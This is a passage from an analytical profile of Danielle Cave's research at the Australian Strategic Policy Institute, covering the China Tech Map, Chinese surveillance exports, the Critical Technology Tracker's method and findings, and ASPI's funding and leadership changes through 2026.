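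ASPI's later research complicates the claim. One of its two reports from June 2021 says Chinese regulators had recently tightened their supervision of the technology companies after a decade of fairly light oversight. The party plainly had the power to bring these companies into line, but if it needed to, it can't have been directing them very closely when the map began in 2019. The evidence that the party could control the companies when it wanted to is stronger than the evidence that it was doing so all the time. That was enough to support Cave's case against Huawei in 5G, but it doesn't justify treating every overseas laboratory or university partnership as an act of Chinese policy.

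### Surveillance at home and abroad

The second report, *Mapping more of China's tech giants*, combined the two strands of Cave's research. It added 11 names to the map in November 2019, most of them in artificial intelligence and surveillance. Cave and Ryan wrote it with Vicky Xiuzhong Xu, who had not worked on the April report. The additions included the facial recognition company SenseTime, the speech recognition company iFlytek, the drone maker DJI and ByteDance, which owns TikTok. Another addition, BeiDou, is the Chinese government's satellite navigation system rather than a company.

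For the first time, the company profiles included a summary of each company's activities in Xinjiang. The authors argued that much of the surveillance technology Chinese companies were selling abroad, often with loans from a Chinese state bank, had long been used on people in China, especially Uyghurs. They accused many of the companies of "deeply unethical behavior" in Xinjiang, as quoted in the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette article *Firms abet Uighur crackdown, report says*.

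In mid-2019 Huawei said that it supplied equipment in Xinjiang only through a third party. Cave replied that many of its dealings were directly with local authorities, police and security agencies. Her best evidence was a 2018 announcement of a policing project in the region, archived from a Chinese government website. In it, a Huawei director promised to "unlock a new era of smart policing" together with the Public Security Bureau, which is hard to reconcile with Huawei's account.

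Abroad, Huawei sold "safe city" systems, which connect cameras and other sensors to a police control room. ASPI reported in 2021 that projects in Islamabad and Lahore in Pakistan had run into political, technical and financial trouble. Huawei had signed a new agreement with Saudi Arabia in 2020, and projects in Duisburg in Germany and Valenciennes in France seemed to be continuing. Huawei was therefore helping police in Xinjiang while selling related products to several very different governments. That is a good reason to examine the products closely, but it doesn't show that Duisburg would use them as Xinjiang did.

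Some writers have gone further than this evidence allows. The Lowy Institute's *Belt and Road means big data and facial recognition, too* says that safe-city projects have in effect installed much of Xinjiang's digital security system in Pakistani cities. But Xinjiang's system also depended on a police force willing to detain people in enormous numbers, which technology companies cannot supply. The setbacks that ASPI recorded also suggest that some of the Pakistani equipment was not working very well.

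The reasons for concern are clearer with two smaller companies. CloudWalk had agreed in 2018 to build a facial recognition system for Zimbabwe's security forces, and the November report examined its partnerships with Zimbabwe's government, which also involved biometric data. Meiya Pico, a digital forensics company, worked with China's Ministry of Public Security on aid projects in Southeast and Central Asia that built forensic laboratories and trained police. The Chinese state was therefore taking part in these projects, not just approving a sale.

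ByteDance got most of the press attention. According to ASPI ICPC's *Mapping more of China's tech giants*, a digest of that week's news, the researchers found that the company worked with police bureaus across China, including in Xinjiang, where it helped spread the party-state's propaganda. Days earlier, ByteDance's app TikTok had removed a video in which an American teenager, Feroza Aziz, talked about Xinjiang during a make-up tutorial. TikTok said a moderator had made a mistake and restored her account.

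Ryan pointed out that an app can hide a video without deleting it if its algorithm shows the video to nobody. This made it hard for TikTok, like Huawei before it, to disprove suspicions about it. The evidence about ByteDance's work in China is stronger than the evidence that it was censoring foreigners.

### Did ASPI count too little?

Greitens (2020) argued that the debate over Chinese surveillance technology may have underestimated how far and how fast it had spread. Her examples of possible underestimates included ASPI's April 2019 report, which covered 43 countries. Huawei alone claimed over 700 cities in more than 100 countries in its annual report for 2018.

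ASPI had partly closed this gap before she published. The November 2019 update listed 295 surveillance relationships in 96 countries, but only 115 smart-city or public security projects for all 23 companies and organisations, a small fraction of the number of cities that Huawei alone claimed. Some of ASPI's projects may cover several cities, and Huawei has an incentive to count generously in its marketing, so the true figure is probably between the two.

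A different objection is that the map is organised by company, which makes it easy to overlook the buyers. DGAP, a German foreign policy institute, noted that cities choose Chinese systems for their own reasons. Nairobi and Mombasa in Kenya bought Huawei's mainly to reduce crime, though it is disputed whether they succeeded. An unhappy buyer can also replace Chinese equipment with another supplier's. But DGAP observed that most countries cannot properly secure or inspect such complicated systems, whoever sells them.

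Ryan returned to the subject after large language models, the technology behind chatbots, had changed what surveillance and censorship could do. For *The party's AI*, Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025) tested Chinese models with 200 politically sensitive images and found censorship at several levels of the systems. They also traced the use of AI through China's police, courts and prisons, where iFlytek was a major supplier. They reported that China was developing tools to monitor Uyghur, Tibetan and other minority languages, and wanted to use them on speakers of those languages abroad.

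## Critical technology research and senior posts at ASPI, 2022–2026

After the China Tech Map, Cave helped build a second large database, the Critical Technology Tracker, which ranks countries by their share of the most cited research in each technology. During these years she left the ICPC for a post at the centre of ASPI, under a new executive director.

Justin Bassi took over ASPI in 2022 from Peter Jennings, who had run it since 2012. Defence Connect's *New ASPI executive director named* reported that Bassi had most recently been chief of staff to the foreign minister, Marise Payne. Before that he had advised Malcolm Turnbull on national security.

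Cave was still deputy director of the ICPC in April 2021. By August 2024 she was Director of Executive, Strategy and Research, the title she used in *ASPI's two-decade Critical Technology Tracker* (Wong Leung, Robin and Cave 2024). She still held that position on 7 April 2025, when she was on a UNSW Canberra panel about leadership in strategy and defence. It is unclear when she changed jobs between April 2021 and August 2024.

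Cave oversaw ASPI's research in 2024–25, when the institute published 34 reports and The Strategist ran 995 articles. She did not have formal control of the institute, however. ASPI named Bassi and six council members as its seven "key management personnel" for that year.

ASPI also renamed the ICPC, probably between March 2023 and August 2024. In March 2023 the centre's reports still gave a social media address with the old initials, but by August 2024 Cave's two co-authors worked for "Cyber, Technology and Security". The change could have come earlier if the centre kept its old account name for a time.

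Cave's own articles now covered more subjects. In December 2023 she proposed that Australia appoint a national security adviser with enough influence and autonomy to work closely with foreign counterparts. In April 2024 she wrote about calls for a royal commission into violence against women.

### How the Critical Technology Tracker works

Cave co-wrote the first edition of *ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker* (Gaida, Wong-Leung and colleagues, 2023) with three others, and the August 2024 edition with two. Her name comes last on both. Jennifer Wong-Leung and Stephan Robin, who worked on both editions, are data scientists, so they probably did more of the counting than she did.

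Most of the technologies ASPI studied came from a list of critical technologies that the Australian Government published in 2022, according to ASPI's *List of Technologies* (2025). ASPI started with 44. It added seven technologies relevant to AUKUS (the security pact between Australia, Britain and the United States) in June 2023, 13 in sensors and biotechnology that September, and ten in December 2025, according to its *Our Reports*. The total is now 74.

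For each technology, the analysts search Web of Science, a large index of academic papers, for relevant work. In 2022, Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group gave them material that helped them design the searches. The design matters because a loose search for machine learning, for example, would also pick up biology papers that merely use it.

ASPI then keeps only the most-cited tenth of the papers. According to Coughter's summary of the 2024 report for SSTI, an American innovation policy organisation, ASPI does this because these papers have the most influence on how a technology develops and are likely to lead to patents and breakthroughs. The cut also prevents a country from rising in the ranking just by publishing many papers that are rarely cited. A country's share is its portion of this top tenth over five years.

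The tracker also rates the risk that one country will monopolise a technology. The rating is high if the leading country publishes more than three times as much of this research as its nearest competitor and has at least eight of the world's top ten institutions in the field.

In machine learning, for example, Chinese institutions produced 36.5 per cent of the most cited papers between 2019 and 2023 and American ones 15.4 per cent, according to The Strategist's *Could've seen it coming*. China also had the top five institutions, but its share of papers was only about 2.4 times the American one, too little for a high rating. ASPI gave machine learning a high rating for 2021 to 2025, so in that period China must have had more than three times the share of its nearest competitor and at least eight of the top ten institutions.

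In natural language processing, the field of getting computers to handle human language, the United States led by 24.8 per cent to 24.1 between 2019 and 2023. That narrow lead and China's huge lead in machine learning each count as one in a tally of the technologies each country leads.

### How the lead passed to China

The August 2024 edition extended the data back to 2003. It produced the project's best-known result, that China led in 57 of 64 technologies between 2019 and 2023, up from three between 2003 and 2007. Cave and her co-authors wrote that China and the United States had "effectively switched places", as Information Age reported. In machine learning, China's annual share passed that of the United States in 2017.

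Cave was not an author of the December 2025 update. Wong-Leung, Robin and Linus Cohen wrote it, according to ASPI's newsletter. They found China ahead in 66 of the 74 technologies and the United States in the other eight, according to Capital Brief's *China dominates in technology research as ASPI urges governments to partner*. The technologies with a high monopoly risk included generative AI, computer vision, and cloud and edge computing.

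The Strategist's *ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker* reports that China leads in 69 technologies in the newer 2026 edition, having taken the lead from the United States in natural language processing, genetic engineering, and nuclear medicine and radiotherapy.

| Papers published | Technologies tracked | China first | Share of technologies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003–2007 | 64 | 3 | 5% |
| 2019–2023 | 64 | 57 | 89% |
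| 2020–2024 | 74 | 66 | 89% |
| 2021–2025 | 74 | 69 | 93% |

The rise from 57 to 66 in the number of technologies in which China leads is little evidence of progress, because ASPI had added ten technologies and China's proportion stayed the same. The rise to 69 is a real change, though the American leads in those three fields had been narrow. China's share of the most cited research went up in all 74 technologies, and the number with a high monopoly risk rose from 33 to 41. Both results are better evidence than the number of technologies in which China leads.

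Comparing only China and the United States also leaves out India, which now ranks in the top five in 56 technologies and is ahead of the United States in 16 of the technologies that China leads. Britain is still in the top five in 40 technologies, after dropping out in eight. Australia is in the top five in eight.

### What citations can predict

In September 2024, Cave described China as "the overwhelming leader in technological research". ASPI's larger claim is that research leadership is an early sign of future technological strength. The subtitle of the 2023 report, "The global race for future power", suggests that ASPI considered the stakes high.

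Steven Hai, a political economist at Xi'an Jiaotong–Liverpool University in Suzhou, thinks the tracker is good at measuring academic momentum but cannot show a country's overall capacity to innovate. In e-mc2.gr's *China leads research in 90% of crucial technologies*, Hai also warned against reading the results as "a collapse of American power", because the United States is still important in these technologies.

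ASPI and Hai agree about what the tracker measures. The Strategist's *ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker* (2025) says that it measures research performance, not a country's overall strength. ASPI (2023) had already warned that turning even impressive research into technology can be difficult, and also takes investment, effective manufacturing and the right policies. It is still unclear how well a lead in research predicts a lead in industry or weapons several years later.

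ASPI's favourite example is DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose cheap, capable AI model sent American technology shares down in January 2025. ASPI said its tracker had made the advance foreseeable. Several of the model's main researchers had studied at Tsinghua University, which ranked second in the world for machine learning research.

This is partly fair, but ASPI made the connection afterwards. Its data showed China far ahead in machine learning research but the United States slightly ahead in natural language processing, which is closer to what DeepSeek's model does. No one could have predicted from either set of figures which company would succeed, or when. The same article acknowledged that the United States still had more of the world's pioneering AI companies, although it produced less than half as much top machine learning research as China.

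Iran offers mixed evidence on whether strong research leads to practical capability. It ranked fourth in highly cited research on drones and swarming robots between 2011 and 2015, years before Russia used Iranian drones in Ukraine. But the 2026 update puts Iran ahead of the United States, the world's largest producer of biofuels, in biofuels research.

A proper test would take the countries that led research in each technology in 2003–2007 and check which of them led the matching industries ten or fifteen years later, including cases where a research lead did not lead to an industrial one. ASPI now has the research data for that comparison. It is also adding patent data with help from IP Australia, the government's patent office. Patents are closer to industry than research is, though many never become products.

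Scientists in other countries can read China's published papers, so a high "monopoly" rating does not mean that China controls the knowledge in them. The risk is that the people, laboratories and practical experience needed to use that knowledge will gather in one country. That worry is reasonable and fits ASPI's decision to count institutions as well as papers.

The tracker is a good guide to where a country is putting its scientific effort, but a much weaker guide to what its factories or armed forces can do. Cave and her co-authors had a strong case that governments should take China's research seriously, but less evidence for definite claims about its future power.

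### Who paid for the research

The US State Department, the Australian Government and the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American foundation concerned with technological competition, funded the tracker from 2022 to 2024, according to ASPI's *Funding & Team* (2026). Gaida, Wong-Leung and colleagues say on an older page that the State Department money came from its Global Engagement Center, which worked against foreign propaganda. These funders had an interest in drawing attention to China's progress. That is less of a problem for a count of papers than for a report based on judgement, since anyone with access to the same index can repeat the count. But ASPI's own figures have become harder to check because it began charging for subscriptions to its data products in 2025.

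Australian agencies have also paid, including the Office of National Intelligence, which gave A$164,800 for the tracker in 2024–25. That office replaced the Office of National Assessments, where Cave once worked.

In July 2021, before she took the senior post, Cave argued that think tanks' best work is often work that nobody will fund, because it is hard to convince funders of the merit of groundbreaking research. Three years later, the government was deciding how to fund ASPI.

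Peter Varghese, a former head of Australia's foreign affairs department, delivered a review of government funding for strategic research in July 2024. The government published its response on 19 December. By ASPI's account, Varghese praised its groundbreaking work, including on China and human rights, the field in which Cave had helped lead its research. But he also recommended:

- putting an observer from the Defence Department on ASPI's council, while giving the council more say over its own membership
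- ending government funding for ASPI's Washington office after June 2025
- replacing direct operating grants with competitive ones from 2027
- helping ASPI to qualify for tax-deductible donations.

The two Defence grants affected, for Canberra and Washington, totalled A$6.5 million in 2024–25, or 45 per cent of ASPI's revenue of A$14.3 million. ASPI received A$1,050 in donations that year. Its *2025-26 Corporate Plan* (2025) says the core Defence grant will end by 30 June 2027 and lists replacing it among ASPI's main challenges.

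Bassi responded in The Australian under the headline "Make no mistake, command and control will crush ASPI's independence". By the following October he and the council's chair, Gai Brodtmann, were much milder in the annual report, writing that the review had presented "some funding challenges" but also confirmed the value of independent think tanks.

Competition for grants would let newer institutes bid for money that ASPI had been getting automatically, which is a sensible aim. The drawback, going by Cave's 2021 argument, is that institutes would have to persuade whoever awards the grants in advance that a project is worth doing, which might have been difficult for the first satellite study of the Xinjiang camps.

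The 2025 freeze on US grants put a smaller part of ASPI's income at risk. ASPI reported about A$792,000 from the State Department for 2024–25, between five and six per cent of its revenue. The largest share was for a project on persuasive technology.

Critics also questioned whether ASPI was independent of its funders. In January 2025 its analyst Euan Graham answered one critic, the historian James Curran, in an Australian Financial Review article headed "ASPI is and will remain independent". As formal safeguards, ASPI discloses every funder and has major reports peer reviewed internally and externally. Disclosure lets readers find conflicts of interest, though it doesn't remove them. ASPI's accounts show, for example, that Cisco, which competes with Huawei in network equipment, paid A$100,000 for a project on high-risk vendors in Asia and the Pacific.

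Cave seems to have left the public defence to her colleagues. ASPI's list of articles its staff published elsewhere in 2024–25 includes only one credited to her, about American scientists.

### American scientists, AI and Cave's departure

Cave wrote that article for the Sydney Morning Herald and The Age in March 2025, and The Strategist also published it as *As Trump sacks scientists, Australia should hire them* (2025). The Trump administration was cancelling research grants and jobs, and she called this a "once-in-a-century brain gain opportunity" for Australia. She wanted to bring Australians home from places such as Silicon Valley and offer fast-track visas to leading scientists in the United States who had lost jobs or funding.

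The Department of Home Affairs would set up a small taskforce to identify the people Australia most needed. The embassy in Washington would find out who had lost funding, and officials would put scientists in touch with universities and investors. Cave hoped wealthy Australians would help pay in exceptional cases.

Her reason, which also lay behind the tracker, was that Australia, unlike its larger partners, had not spent decades building a technology sector and was "increasingly in danger of being completely left behind". To show that visas could work quickly, she cited Canada, which had received applications from 10,000 foreign technology workers in the United States within 48 hours.

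That example shows that technology workers wanted visas, but a scientist who has lost a laboratory needs a new one as well as a visa. Cave acknowledged that Australia spent less on research and development than the OECD average. She did not say what her plan would cost or how many scientists Australian universities could support. ASPI's 2026 update backed joining Horizon Europe, the European Union's research fund, as a different way to make up for Australia's size.

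In the article, Cave mentioned AI only briefly, as one of the industries in which Australia's partners were strong, and listed its use in national security among the work that the American cuts were affecting. The Sydney Dialogue's *ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker* describes a session on the tracker at ASPI's technology conference, in which she and Jamie Gaida discussed which companies dominated AI. These remarks do not amount to a policy on AI. She had been more direct in her 2018 interview, when she warned about the spread of AI and surveillance tools.

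By June 2026 Cave had left ASPI. On the tracker's team page, ASPI thanks her, alongside Hanson, Gaida and Robin, as one of several former staff who made "major, foundational and valuable contributions". Of the four people who wrote the 2023 report, only Wong-Leung was still at ASPI, and she now leads the project. ASPI gives no date or reason for Cave's departure and does not name a successor on that page.

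Cave almost certainly had no part in running ASPI's Artificial Intelligence and Security Program, which started after she left. Hollingworth (2026), in *ASPI launches AI and Security Program to tackle national security challenges*, reported the launch on 31 July 2026 and named David Wroe, who organises the Sydney Dialogue, as the program's leader. The program covers international competition over AI, cyber threats, the protection of critical infrastructure and the use of AI in defence. By 8 October, ASPI was advertising for a senior analyst or a new head to continue the work (ASPI, *Job Ad*, 2026).
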